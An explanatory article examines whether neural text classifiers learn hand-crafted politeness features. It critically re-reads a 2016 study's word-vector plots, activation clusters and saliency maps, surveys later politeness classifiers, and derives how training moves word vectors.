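# Do neural text classifiers learn hand-crafted linguistic features? What word-vector projections before and after training can show

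## Hand-crafted features, neural text classifiers and word vectors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "polite" or "impolite" to a request. Before neural networks took over much of this work, people who built classifiers listed properties of a text that might bear on the label, wrote code to detect each one, and trained a statistical model to weigh them. These properties are called hand-crafted features. Some are crude, such as the number of words in a text and the average length of a word, which are both used in *INFODENS* (Taie, Rubino and van Genabith, 2018). Others come from linguistic theory, such as whether a text contains an expression of gratitude.

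A neural classifier takes the words themselves as input instead of such a list, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. These numbers have no names, so one can't look up how much weight the model puts on each feature, as one could, at least in theory, with the older systems. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveys the research that grew out of this problem, much of which examines whether networks learn the concepts that people used to supply by hand.

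### Politeness as a set of twenty features

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) provides a convenient test case because its features have both a theory and human ratings behind them. People rated the politeness of 4,353 requests that Wikipedia editors left on each other's talk pages and 6,604 requests that users posted as comments on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each request had exactly two sentences, the second ending in a question mark.

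Five people rated every request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. Because raters can use the slider differently, the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale before averaging the five. The politeness scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

Raters agreed much more often about the most and least polite requests than about those in between. All five raters fell on the same side of neutral for 62% of the Wikipedia requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. The researchers therefore excluded the middle half from the classification task and labeled the top quarter "polite" and the bottom quarter "impolite", which left 1,089 Wikipedia requests in each class. Their reported accuracies apply only to these clearer cases.

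The hand-crafted features are twenty politeness strategies, most of them drawn from the linguistic literature on how speakers soften, or fail to soften, an imposition. A program detects each strategy using word lists and patterns in a dependency parse, a computed map of which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. To find hedges, for instance, it looks for a verb that has a grammatical subject and appears on a published list of hedging verbs, as in "I suggest we start with". A strategy's score is the average politeness of the requests that contain it. Gratitude scores 0.87, well over a standard deviation above the mean, and Direct question ("What is your native language?") scores −0.27.

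The word "please" scores 0.49 inside a sentence and −0.30 at the start of one. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that a mid-sentence "please" can combine with indirect phrasing, as in "Could you please say more", whereas an opening "please" usually introduces a command, as in "Please do not remove warnings". Strategies tend to occur together, so a word's score also reflects the words around it, and some of the 0.49 may be due to "could you".

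The researchers then trained two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier that looks for the boundary separating two classes by the widest margin. The first used only individual words that appeared at least ten times as features. It labelled 79.84% of the Wikipedia requests correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The second added the twenty strategies to the same word features and reached 83.79%. As a human benchmark, the researchers collected three new ratings for each request, and the average rating fell on the same side as the original label 86.72% of the time. All three figures were lower when the classifiers were trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, but the strategies still helped. The classifier with strategies reached 67.53%, compared with 64.23% for words alone and 80.89% for humans.

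The words-only classifier already had a feature for "please" and presumably one for "thanks", so the four points that the strategies added on Wikipedia must come from something that separate word counts miss or make hard to learn. That could be a word's position, a phrase, or the grouping of many words into one feature, including some too rare to have had their own. Whether a single word is enough to identify a strategy will matter a good deal when words are represented as vectors.

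### From words to vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first turn words into numbers. The embedding layer does this with a table that has one row for each word in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a word vector. For a five-word request, the embedding layer looks up five rows, and the rest of the network operates on them.

The table can start with random values, which training then adjusts. Alternatively, the vectors can be pre-trained on a different task that needs only unlabelled text, such as predicting a word from its neighbours. Words that occur in similar surroundings then end up with similar vectors. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) started a sentence classifier with vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. He tried both keeping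 the vectors fixed and fine-tuning them, which means letting training on the labelled task adjust them further.

On a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, word vectors initialised at random gave 82.7% accuracy, frozen pre-trained vectors 86.8%, and fine-tuned vectors 87.2%. Most of the improvement came from pre-training rather than fine-tuning. On two of Kim's seven datasets, the frozen vectors did slightly better than the fine-tuned ones. A classifier can evidently do quite well on this kind of task with frozen word vectors, because its other parts can still learn.

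In Kim's model those other parts are mainly filters. The model is a convolutional network, or CNN, and Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, later trained one of the same general design on the politeness corpus. A filter is a set of weights that covers a short window of words, say three. It slides along the text and computes one number at each position *i*:

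*c*ᵢ = *f*(**w** · **x**ᵢ + *b*)

Here **x**ᵢ is the word vectors in the window laid end to end, **w** is the filter's weights, *b* is a constant, and *f* is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest *c*ᵢ in the text. Kim used 300 filters, with windows of three, four and five words, so each sentence became 300 numbers. A final layer weighs these and turns them into a probability for each label.

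For example, suppose the words in the request "Could you please say more" have these two-number vectors: could (1, 0), you (0, 1), please (1, 1), say (−1, 0) and more (0, −1). Suppose also that a filter has weights (2, 0) for the first word of the window, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 0) for the third, and that *b* is −1.

| Window | Contributions of the three words | After adding *b* | After *f* |
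|---|---|---|---|
| could you please | 2 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| you please say | 0 + 1 − 1 | −1 | 0 |
| please say more | 2 + 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |

Max pooling keeps the 3. Without its first two words, the request becomes "Please say more", which has only one window, and the filter's output is 1. If the final layer gives this filter a positive weight, the network will rate the first request as more polite than the second, roughly as the human raters did with the two uses of "please". But the vector for "please" was (1, 1) both times. The filter encodes the pattern that "please" sounds more polite after "could you", so someone who inspected only the embedding table would not see it.

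Pooling discards the position of the best window in the text, so a filter of this sort can detect "please at the start of a sentence" only from the neighbouring words, such as a full stop just before it, if full stops count as words.

### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, handle context differently. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) also begins with a table, which has 30,000 entries for words and pieces of words. It adds two vectors to each looked-up row, one for the position in the text and one for which of two input segments the word belongs to. Each of its layers, twelve in the smaller version, then recomputes every word's vector using the vectors of all the other words in the text. After a few layers, the vector for "please" following "could you" differs from its vector at the start of a command.

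During pre-training, BERT mainly learns to predict hidden words from the rest of the text, with 15% of positions chosen for prediction. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the network's parameters, including the embedding table, on the labelled task.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in, by calculating the largest share of the vector's variation across sentences that a single fixed vector could account for. In BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, this share averaged under 5%, after a correction for the fact that the vectors of all words in these models point in broadly similar directions. The vectors that varied most belonged to function words such as "the", "of" and "to", which appear in a great variety of sentences, rather than to words with several dictionary meanings.

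A transformer still has an embedding table at the bottom, and one can plot it like a CNN's. The plot has the same limitation, though, and leaves out nearly all of what the upper layers do with a word.

### Which strategies can a word vector carry?

Sorting the twenty strategies shows how far this limitation extends. The 2013 article only outlines its detectors, but a later re-creation in the R programming language, documented as *Politeness Features*, has word lists and patterns that readers can inspect. It emulates the original features and may differ from them in details. Under its rules, the strategies divide as follows, with the 2013 human scores in brackets.

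| What the detector mainly needs | Politeness strategies |
|---|---|
| A word from a list, anywhere in the text | Gratitude (0.87), Greeting (0.43), Apologizing (0.36), Hedges (0.14), Positive lexicon (0.12), First person plural (0.08), Negative lexicon (−0.13), Factuality (−0.38) |
| A word in a particular place | Deference (0.78), Please (0.49), First person start (0.12), First person (0.08), Second person (0.05), Direct question (−0.27), Please start (−0.30), Second person start (−0.30), Direct start (−0.43) |
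| A phrase | Indirect, "by the way" (0.63), Counterfactual modal, "could you" (0.47), Indicative modal, "can you" (0.09) |

Eight of the twenty features are essentially lists of words, though some of their detectors also check grammar. The code for Apologizing accepts "sorry" anywhere but also looks for the grammatical pattern behind "excuse me", and the original hedge detector required a verb with a subject. If one of these eight features showed up among word vectors, the words on its list would sit close together or all lie in the same direction from the rest.

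It is hard to say what to look for with the other twelve. In the code, Deference is "great", "good" or "nice" as the first word of a sentence, and Direct question is "what" or "why" as the first or second word. "You" scores −0.30 at the start of a sentence and 0.05 elsewhere, but both uses share one row of the table, as do the two kinds of "please". A plot of the table therefore has one point for "please", regardless of its position in the request, and cannot show directly whether the network distinguishes the two kinds.

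A word-vector projection could give indirect evidence of how a network uses "please". If fine-tuning adjusts the word vectors, every occurrence of "please" in the training data updates the same vector, which settles where those updates balance. If it ends up between the vectors for polite and impolite words, the network might make little use of "please", or it might treat polite and impolite uses in opposite ways and distinguish them in its filters. The vector's position is consistent with both explanations.

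### Three meanings of "learned"

Even for Gratitude, the friendliest case for a plot, the claim that a network has learned the feature can mean three different things.

Saying that a classifier has learned a feature can mean that the feature is *readable from the representation*, the numbers the network computes for a word or a text at any layer. The usual test is to train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the feature from those numbers. This test is easy to pass at the embedding layer. Every word has its own row in the embedding table, so even a table of random numbers, before any training, contains enough information to tell "thanks" from other words.

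Learning a feature can mean that the feature *shapes the geometry* of the word vectors, so that "thanks" and "appreciate" lie near each other or differ from other words in some consistent direction. A random table lacks this structure, but a pre-trained table may have it before the classifier is trained on any politeness labels, because people use the two words in similar sentences. Comparing the table before and after training is therefore more informative than looking only at the finished table.

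Or it can mean that the feature *affects the output*, so that the network's politeness rating would change if the gratitude were removed and all else stayed the same. Philosophers who write about representation often require something like this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion that a system represents a property only if it uses the information about that property to perform its task.

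Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make similar distinctions across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. They separate information that an internal state carries, information in a format that later stages could use, and information that later stages do use. They illustrate the difference between the first two with the signal leaving the retina, which contains the identity of the object in view but needs much more processing by the brain before a simple readout could name the object. They also note that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and have no effect on behaviour.

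Something close to this happened in a 2017 experiment on a translation network, described by Belinkov and Glass. A classifier could recover the correct tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the tense information in the vectors apparently didn't reach the output.

A plot of word vectors shows only the geometry that survives the reduction to two dimensions. Researchers usually make that reduction with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that methods which favour high-variance features may miss others that are important to a model's computations. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, gives the extreme example of homomorphic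 encryption, a technique for calculating with data while they stay encrypted. The calculation gives the right result even though the encrypted numbers show no recognisable pattern. No one expects a politeness classifier to work this way, but the example shows that a system can compute with a feature without representing it in a way that a plot would reveal.

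## The politeness study that plotted word vectors before and after training

In 2016, Aubakirova and Bansal used a plot of this kind and two other ways of inspecting a network to find out what a politeness classifier had learned. They trained a CNN on the Wikipedia requests without giving it any of the twenty strategies, and concluded that it had learned several of them anyway, plus two that the 2013 researchers had missed. When they added the two new strategies to the older feature-based classifier, its accuracy rose slightly.

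The study's classifier is long out of date, but the paper is short enough to check almost line by line. The word-vector plot is its weakest evidence, and adding features is the most useful idea in it.

### The classifier and its accuracy

The network is a smaller version of Kim's. It starts with word vectors of 300 numbers each, which are pre-trained with word2vec and then fine-tuned. It has 75 filters for each window length of three, four and five words, so max pooling turns a request into 225 numbers.

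Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tested their classifiers by leaving out one request, training on all the others, predicting the missing one, and repeating this for every request. That is too slow for a neural network. Aubakirova and Bansal instead shuffled the Wikipedia requests and used 1,523 for training, 218 for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 436 for testing. They also retrained the older classifiers on this split.

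| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Words and the 2013 strategies | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| Words and strategies, revised after the CNN analysis | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| CNN | 85.8% | 66.4% |

On Wikipedia, the CNN got about 374 of the 436 test requests right and the classifier with the 2013 strategies about 360.

On Stack Exchange, the CNN beats only the retrained version of the classifier with strategies. *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) repeats the figures and describes a test in which the classifiers learn from Wikipedia and then label the whole Stack Exchange set. In the same kind of test in 2013, the classifier with strategies reached 67.53%, above the CNN's 66.4%. It presumably had more training data, because the test requests came from a separate site and no Wikipedia requests had to be held back.

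### Finding strategies in clusters of requests

Aubakirova and Bansal borrowed activation clustering from computer vision. The method starts from the 225 numbers that max pooling produces for each request. For each filter, it automatically groups the requests that produce the highest outputs. A person then reads each group and looks for a shared feature to name.

They found clusters for Gratitude, Greeting, Positive lexicon, Deference, Counterfactual modal and Direct question. The Deference cluster included "nice work so far on your rewrite" and "hey, good work on the new pages". Other clusters didn't quite follow the 2013 definitions. One consisted of requests with "thanks for", a narrower pattern than Gratitude, and another combined "do you mind" with "could you" and "would you". They don't report how many of the 225 clusters had no theme they could name.

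For strategies that depend on a phrase, clusters are better evidence than a plot of word vectors, because a filter covers several words at once. But a cluster consists of whole requests, and a filter's output comes from a single window of at most five words, so the theme a reader notices may lie outside that window.

This seems to have happened with one of the extensions. Aubakirova and Bansal report that the filter for "could you" also has high outputs on requests where "please" comes several words after "can", as in "can you delete it again, please?" They suggest that this combination works much like "could you". If the comma counts as a word, as it normally does with the software they used, "can" to "please" spans seven words in this example and at least six in their others. No filter in this network could cover both. The high output might come from "can you" alone or from "please?" alone,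 although the final layer could combine evidence from several filters. A record of the winning window for each request would show which words produced the high output, but they list only the requests.

Some clusters matched nothing on the 2013 list. Requests in one contained indefinite pronouns such as "something" and "somebody", as in "am i missing something here?" Requests in another contained strings of question marks ("helllo?????"), and those in a third contained ellipses. Every request in the corpus ends in a question mark, so the repetition must be what sets "?????" apart.

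Aubakirova and Bansal gave these two new strategies the same kind of politeness score as the original twenty. Indefinite pronouns scored −0.13, and 39% of the requests containing them fell in the most polite quarter of the data. Punctuation scored −0.71, with 62% in that quarter.

The two figures for punctuation, an average politeness score of −0.71 and 62% of requests in the top quarter, can hardly both be right. No 2013 strategy with a negative score has more than 22% of its requests in the top quarter. If the politeness scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.7, are roughly bell-shaped, the top quarter starts at about 0.47. With 62% of the punctuation requests above that line, the other 38% would have to average −2.6 or lower, nearly four standard deviations below the mean, to bring the overall average down to −0.71. Most likely, 62% is the share in the *least* polite quarter. Aubakirova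 and Bansal nevertheless rank punctuation third among all strategies for its share in the top quarter, after Gratitude and Deference.

The 39% for indefinite pronouns is less clearly wrong, but they may have misread it. They analysed only the training and validation sets, which contain the most and least polite quarters of the data in about equal numbers. If the 39% comes from those sets, the baseline is 50%, not 25%, and indefinite pronouns are a mild sign of impoliteness, as the −0.13 suggests. They instead compare the 39% with the 30% for Second person in the 2013 table, and count the higher percentage in the new feature's favour.

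### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how sensitive the classifier's output is to each word of one particular request. Let *S* be the network's score for the correct label and *e* one of the numbers in one of the word vectors. The saliency of that number is

|∂*S* / ∂*e*|

which is the size of the change in *S* per unit of a very small change in *e*. A five-word request has 5 × 300 = 1,500 such values, and Aubakirova and Bansal drew them as a heat map.

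The earlier filter example shows how saliency is calculated. The filter had its highest output on the window "could you please", with weights of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the three words. Suppose *S* is this output. If the first number in the vector for "could" goes up by 0.01, *S* goes up by 0.02. The same change to the second number for "you" or the first number for "please" raises *S* by only 0.01. A small change to "say" or "more" has no effect, because max pooling discarded the outputs from the windows that contain them. So "could" has the highest saliency, "you" and "please" have half as much, and the last two words have none. In the real network, all 225 filters can contribute to *S*, each with its own weight in the final layer.

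Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a word that pushes the output towards "polite" can look the same on the map as one that pushes it towards "impolite".

Aubakirova and Bansal show nine saliency maps, all for requests that the network classified correctly. In one, "help" has far higher saliency than "could you" or "please". They say this is because asking for help reduces social distance. In another, "why would you" has the highest saliency, and "somebody" is also fairly high, which fits the cluster of indefinite pronouns.

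They also compare the saliency maps with the human scores from 2013. In a request that starts with "hey" and later includes "thanks for", the greeting has low saliency and the thanks have high. They note that Gratitude also has the higher human score (0.87, compared with 0.43 for Greeting).

In the appendix, however, they discuss a request that contains "hi", "can you please tell me" and "very nice", in which "hi" has the highest saliency. They say that this matches the human scores, which they list as 0.87 for Greeting, 0.49 for Please and 0.12 for Positive lexicon. But 0.87 is the score for Gratitude, and the correct score for Greeting is 0.43. That is slightly below Please, so the human scores give no reason to expect "hi" to have higher saliency than "please". They only support "hi" having higher saliency than "very nice".

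Even with the right numbers, nine hand-picked maps could illustrate a match with the human scores but not establish one. Establishing a match would require averaging the saliency of each strategy's words over all the requests that contain them.

### What moved on the plot

For the plot, Aubakirova and Bansal chose key words from the 2013 strategies and from their new clusters. They took each word's vector before and after training and used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to two dimensions. Red points show the words before training, and blue points show them after.

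| Words | Reported position or movement | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| "hi", "appreciate", "great" | Already close, and closer still after training | Training groups words by whether they are polite or impolite |
| "thanks" | Clearly separate, on the positive side | "Thanks" is important to the network's decision |
| "something" | Near "why" and "what" | None stated, though it would fit the view that indefinite pronouns are impolite |
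| "please" | Further from the positive words | Its effect depends on its place in the sentence |
| "could", "would", "can" | All much further from the positive words; "could" and "would" move apart, "can" and "would" keep their distance | "Could" may have a much stronger sentiment |

"Hi", "appreciate" and "great" plausibly moved closer together. They were already close before training on the politeness labels, so pre-training must explain part of their closeness, and only the further tightening can be due to the labels. It is hard to tell how unusual that tightening is, because Aubakirova and Bansal give no distances and chose only key words, leaving out neutral ones, such as "article" or "page", that could serve as a comparison. These three words would also move closer if training drew most of the vocabulary together a little.

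The separate position of "thanks" raises a different problem. Three polite words moving together counts as a sign that the network has learned their polarity, but so does "thanks" standing apart from them. Because this interpretation fits both outcomes, the plot is a weak test of it.

The positions of "thanks" and "appreciate" on the plot are also not what one would expect from a distinct Gratitude feature. Both words are typical of that strategy, so they would be neighbours if training had gathered its words in one place. But "appreciate" is with a greeting and a word of praise, and "thanks" is somewhere else. The network could instead be arranging words by how strongly they signal politeness, with "thanks" at the far end.

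A separate position also doesn't show that a word is important to the decision, which depends on the filters and the final layer too, and these aren't on the plot. Aubakirova and Bansal mention the saliency maps in support. The high values for "thanks for" are more direct evidence, but they come from the maps rather than the plot.

The text doesn't make clear whether "something" moved towards "why" and "what" or started near them, so at least some of the closeness could come from pre-training.

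During training, "please" moved away from the polite words, which fits its mixed human scores. But the plot has only one point for both uses of the word, so it doesn't show how the network treats each use.

The modal verbs are the hardest words to explain if the plot is read as a map of politeness. Human raters gave requests with "could you" or "would you" an average score of 0.47, slightly more than those with a greeting and much more than those with positive words like "great". Yet training moved "could" and "would" away from "hi" and "great", when one would expect it to bring them closer. It also moved "can" away, though the strategy that uses it scores only 0.09. Aubakirova and Bansal report this without explaining it. The network may still have learned the "could you" strategy, since its filters could detect the phrase, but in that case distance from "great" is a poor guide to how strongly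 the network associates a word with politeness.

Their remark that "could" might have a far stronger sentiment than "would" is rightly cautious, because an increase in distance doesn't show whether a word has become more positive or more negative. The 2013 table treats the two words as one strategy, so it has no separate scores for them. They could have checked the difference directly by comparing the corpus's average human ratings for requests with "could" and requests with "would".

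Aubakirova and Bansal leave out three details that affect all of these readings. They don't say whether they fitted the principal components to the vectors from before training, those from after it, or both together, so it is unclear whether the red and blue points share the same axes. They also don't say how much of the variation in the original 300 dimensions the two plotted dimensions keep, or whether they trained the network more than once. The filters start from random values, so a change in the distance between two particular words might not happen again in another run.

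### Adding the discoveries back as features

Aubakirova and Bansal finished by testing their interpretation, so the study offers more than suggestive pictures. They wrote detectors for indefinite pronouns and punctuation, added them to the older classifier, and measured its accuracy on test requests they had kept out of the analysis. If the clusters had been accidents of the training data, there would have been no reason for accuracy to rise.

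Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8% on Wikipedia, closing 1.2 points of the 3.2-point gap to the CNN, and from 65.2% to 65.7% on Stack Exchange. According to a footnote, the researchers also removed the five existing features for first-person and second-person pronouns, partly because these had weaker activations and saliency than the new pronoun feature and partly because of the doubtful top-quarter percentages. They attribute about half of the improvement to this removal, which leaves roughly 0.6 points on Wikipedia for the two discoveries, or two to three requests out of 436.

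Even the full 1.2 points amount to only about five requests. The accuracy of a classifier depends partly on which requests happen to be in the test set, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary from one random test set to another. For an accuracy *p* on *n* requests, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.83 × 0.17 / 436) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, which is more than the gain. This comparison is only a rough guide, however, because both versions of the classifier labelled the same requests. An unusually difficult test set would lower both accuracies, and that shared bad luck cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

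A paired test takes this into account by looking only at the requests on which the two classifiers disagree. The usual choice is McNemar's test. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss between the classifiers and calculates the probability, called the *p*-value, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. A net gain of five requests could come from many different splits:

| Only the revised classifier is right | Only the earlier classifier is right | *p*-value |
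|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.55 |

Aubakirova and Bansal don't report the split, but even the most favourable one would give a *p*-value above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The CNN's lead of 14 requests over the unrevised classifier could fall on either side of that threshold, depending on how many requests the two classified differently. If they differed on 40, with the CNN right on 27 and the other classifier right on 13, the *p*-value would be about 0.04. If they differed on 60 (37 to 23), it would be about 0.09.

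The 2013 strategies reached 83.79% in the original leave-one-out test and 82.6% when Aubakirova and Bansal retrained the classifier on their own split, so changing the set-up lowered accuracy by about as much as the revision raised it. The revised score of 83.8% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 436, since 365 would be 83.7% and 366 would be 83.9%. It could be an average over several runs, in which case Aubakirova and Bansal had somewhat better evidence than they reported.

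The Stack Exchange result gives the new features modest support, using requests that played no part in finding them. The half-point gain is about 17 requests if the test covered all 3,302. The features probably help a little, but the gain is too small to be sure. A larger gain would establish that they carry information about politeness, but it would not show whether the CNN itself relies on them.

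### Politeness classifiers since 2016

Niu and Bansal added an LSTM layer before the CNN's filters. It reads the words in order, in both directions, and carries information from one word to the next, so each window now contains some information about the rest of the request. Accuracy on Wikipedia was 85.0%, slightly below the CNN's 85.8%, but on Stack Exchange it rose from 66.4% to 70.2%. To explain why they prefer a neural classifier to keyword lists, they cite the 2016 visualisations as showing that such a classifier captures features that depend on combinations of words. The clusters and saliency maps give some support for that, but the plot of single-word vectors can't.

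Transformers then did clearly better on the same data. *TyDIP* (Srinivasan and Choi, 2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,926 of the Wikipedia requests, and the model labelled 91.2% of another 251 correctly. GPT-3, given each request with the question "Is this request polite?" and no labelled examples, labelled 80.8% correctly. This was about as good as the 2016 classifier that used only single words, though on a different test set.

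Fine-tuned transformers also performed best in a comparison on Arabic. Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues (2026), in *ADAB*, tested 40 model configurations on 10,000 texts labelled polite, neutral or impolite. MARBERT, a transformer pre-trained on Arabic social media, scored highest at 91.2%. A support vector machine using weighted word counts reached 84%, close to the 84.3% of the best prompted language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples.

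About 71% of the texts are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score about 71%. Al-Khalifa and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the three classes equal weight. MARBERT's lead is larger on this measure, at 0.86 against 0.71 for each of the other two.

Some researchers are still trying to combine linguistic features with neural networks. In *REFLECT*, Youm, Stocks Natalias and colleagues (2026) added information about semantic roles to BERT, such as who is to perform an action and who receives it. Predicted politeness ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.64 for their best version and 0.62 for the best plain BERT, each from a single training run. They used McNemar's test for sentiment, emotion and formality, where the model chooses between labels, but they report no significance test for the politeness gain. They call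 their analysis of the model's explanations qualitative and illustrative, and they have not yet tested whether the explanations are faithful by changing the input, which they leave for later work.

Researchers still use the 2013 corpus and its strategies. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) counted which words are unusually common in the corpus's polite, neutral and impolite requests, and raised the probability of those words while a language model was writing. When they had GPT-4o classify the resulting texts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it assigned 77% to the intended class, compared with 57% when they only prompted the model. This suggests that word counts alone capture much of what a judge like GPT-4o considers politeness.

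*The FIX Benchmark* (2024) uses word categories from the 2013 study, such as apologies and greetings, to judge whether explanations of a classifier's output make sense to experts. In a follow-up, *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a language model's assessments of politeness cues. They agreed with it about "thank you" and "please", but found that it often overrated hedges and phrases like "could you", whose effect depends more on context. Language models also seem to overuse such devices in their own writing. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), they rely on hedging and indirectness even when people prefer to be friendly or complimentary.

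## How training a classifier moves its word vectors

Training changes a word's vector only through the vector's effect on the classifier's errors. For a small enough classifier, we can write down that effect exactly. At the start of training, a word's vector moves according to how unevenly the word occurs in the two classes. The word's politeness strategy matters only through how often the word occurs in each class.

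### The first step

The simplest classifier with word vectors just averages them. If a request has *T* words with vectors **e**₁, **e**₂ and so on, the output is

*f* = (1/*T*)(**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**_T) · **v**

where **v** is an output vector with as many numbers as each word vector. A positive *f* means "polite" and a negative one "impolite". Let *y* be the true label, 1 for polite and −1 for impolite. The logistic loss, a standard measure of error, is

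log(1 + exp(−*yf*))

This is 0.69 when *f* is zero, 0.05 when *f* is 3 away from zero on the correct side, and 3.05 when it is 3 away on the wrong side.

Gradient descent moves all the trainable numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. If a word occurs *k* times in a request, changing its vector by a small amount **d** changes *f* by (*k*/*T*) **d** · **v**. The helpful direction is therefore **v** if the request is polite and −**v** if it is impolite. The strength of the push depends on

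*g* = 1/(1 + exp(*yf*))

which is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. Over *n* requests, the word moves by

*η* × (average of *y* × *g* × *k*/*T*) × **v**

Before training, the outputs are usually close to zero, so *g* is about 1/2 for every request. If all requests have the same length, the movement of word *s* simplifies to

(*η*/2) *α*ₛ **v**

*α*ₛ = (occurrences in polite requests − occurrences in impolite requests) / *nT*

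The number *α*ₛ is the word's signed frequency, and *nT* is the total number of words in the data.

This example uses four requests of five words each. "Hi, thanks, please check this" and "Hi, thanks for your edit" are polite. "Why did you revert this?" and "Please say why it failed" are impolite.

| Word | Polite occurrences | Impolite occurrences | Signed frequency | First movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
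| thanks | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05*η* **v** |
| hi | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05*η* **v** |
| edit | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025*η* **v** |
| please | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| why | 0 | 2 | −0.10 | −0.05*η* **v** |

Training moves "thanks" and "hi" exactly the same distance in the same direction, though "thanks" expresses Gratitude and "hi" is a Greeting. "Edit" moves half as far in that direction only because it happens to occur in a polite request. In a larger corpus, such coincidences average out for common words, but a rare word may occur only two or three times, all in the same class.

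Pushing two words by the same amount in the same direction does not change the distance between them. Suppose **v** is (1, 0), "thanks" starts at (0.1, 0.2), "hi" starts at (0.1, −0.2), and *η* is 2, so that both words move by (0.1, 0). They end at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), still 0.4 apart. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rises from −0.6 to 0. Cosine similarity typically rises because both vectors gain the same component, but it can fall when both words start on the impolite side of **v**, because the push first shrinks the component they share. Whether training has brought two words "closer" can therefore depend on which measure is used.

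In this example, "thanks" and "hi" also stay the same distance apart for the rest of training, because they occur in the same requests and so get the same pushes. As long as **v** is fixed, all words can move only back and forth along a single line, and the classifier could label all four requests correctly without separating Gratitude from Greeting. Words on the same side of **v** would end up ordered by how much they had been pushed, whatever strategy they belong to.

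"Please" doesn't move at first, but "thanks" and "hi" do. In this example, both get further from "please" if all three start at the same position along **v**. So on a plot like Aubakirova and Bansal's, a word can end up further from the polite words even though its own vector hasn't changed.

Signed frequency also combines how one-sided a word is with how common it is. A word with 550 polite and 450 impolite occurrences has an excess of 100. A word with 50 polite occurrences and no impolite ones has an excess of 50, so it moves half as far, even though it is a much more reliable sign of politeness.

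After the first step, *g* is no longer 1/2 everywhere. For a polite request with an output of 3 it is 0.05, a tenth of its initial value, so training on requests that the classifier already gets right hardly moves their words any more. Two words with equal signed frequencies can then move apart along **v** if one occurs mainly in easy requests and the other in hard ones.

### The same pattern in an attention classifier

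Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a version of the first-step result for a classifier with one attention layer. The classifier's output is a weighted average of the word vectors, rather than an equally weighted one, again multiplied by a fixed **v**. Each word's weight is proportional to exp(**p** · **e**ᵢ), where **p** is an extra vector that training also adjusts.

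If all the vectors start with small random numbers, **p** · **e**ᵢ is close to zero for every word. The weights are then nearly equal, so the attention classifier initially acts almost like an averaging classifier. By Lemma 4.1, each word's vector after one step of gradient descent is its old value plus (*η*/2) *α*ₛ **v** plus an error. The vector **p** hardly changes in this step, so the word vectors reflect the association with the labels before the attention weights do.

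The guarantee on the error is weak for word vectors of ordinary size. With high probability, the error is at most 11*η*/*d*^(1/4), where *d* is the number of coordinates in a word vector. For *d* = 2,048, the size in Wu and colleagues' experiments, this bound is 1.6*η*. The push cannot exceed 0.5*η*, since signed frequency lies between −1 and 1, and for "thanks" in the example it is 0.05*η*. The bound drops below 0.05*η* only when *d* exceeds 2.3 billion. The actual error is probably far smaller than the bound, but the proof doesn't establish this for networks of practical size, so the experiments are better evidence there.

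The researchers used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and a similar amount of data from Yelp, where they counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. They trained all the parameters until the loss stopped falling, then calculated the product of each word's vector with **v**. This product increased with the difference between the word's frequency in positive reviews and its frequency in negative ones. The product with **p** increased with the absolute size of that difference, so words strongly associated with either label received more attention. A two-layer version reached a far lower loss and showed similar patterns.

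The lemma covers only one training step, so it does not guarantee the pattern seen at the end of training. The horizontal axis of these plots shows each word's excess divided by its number of occurrences, rather than signed frequency itself. Wu and colleagues used this scale because it made the plots of real data easier to read. On this scale, "thanks" and "edit" in the example both score 1.

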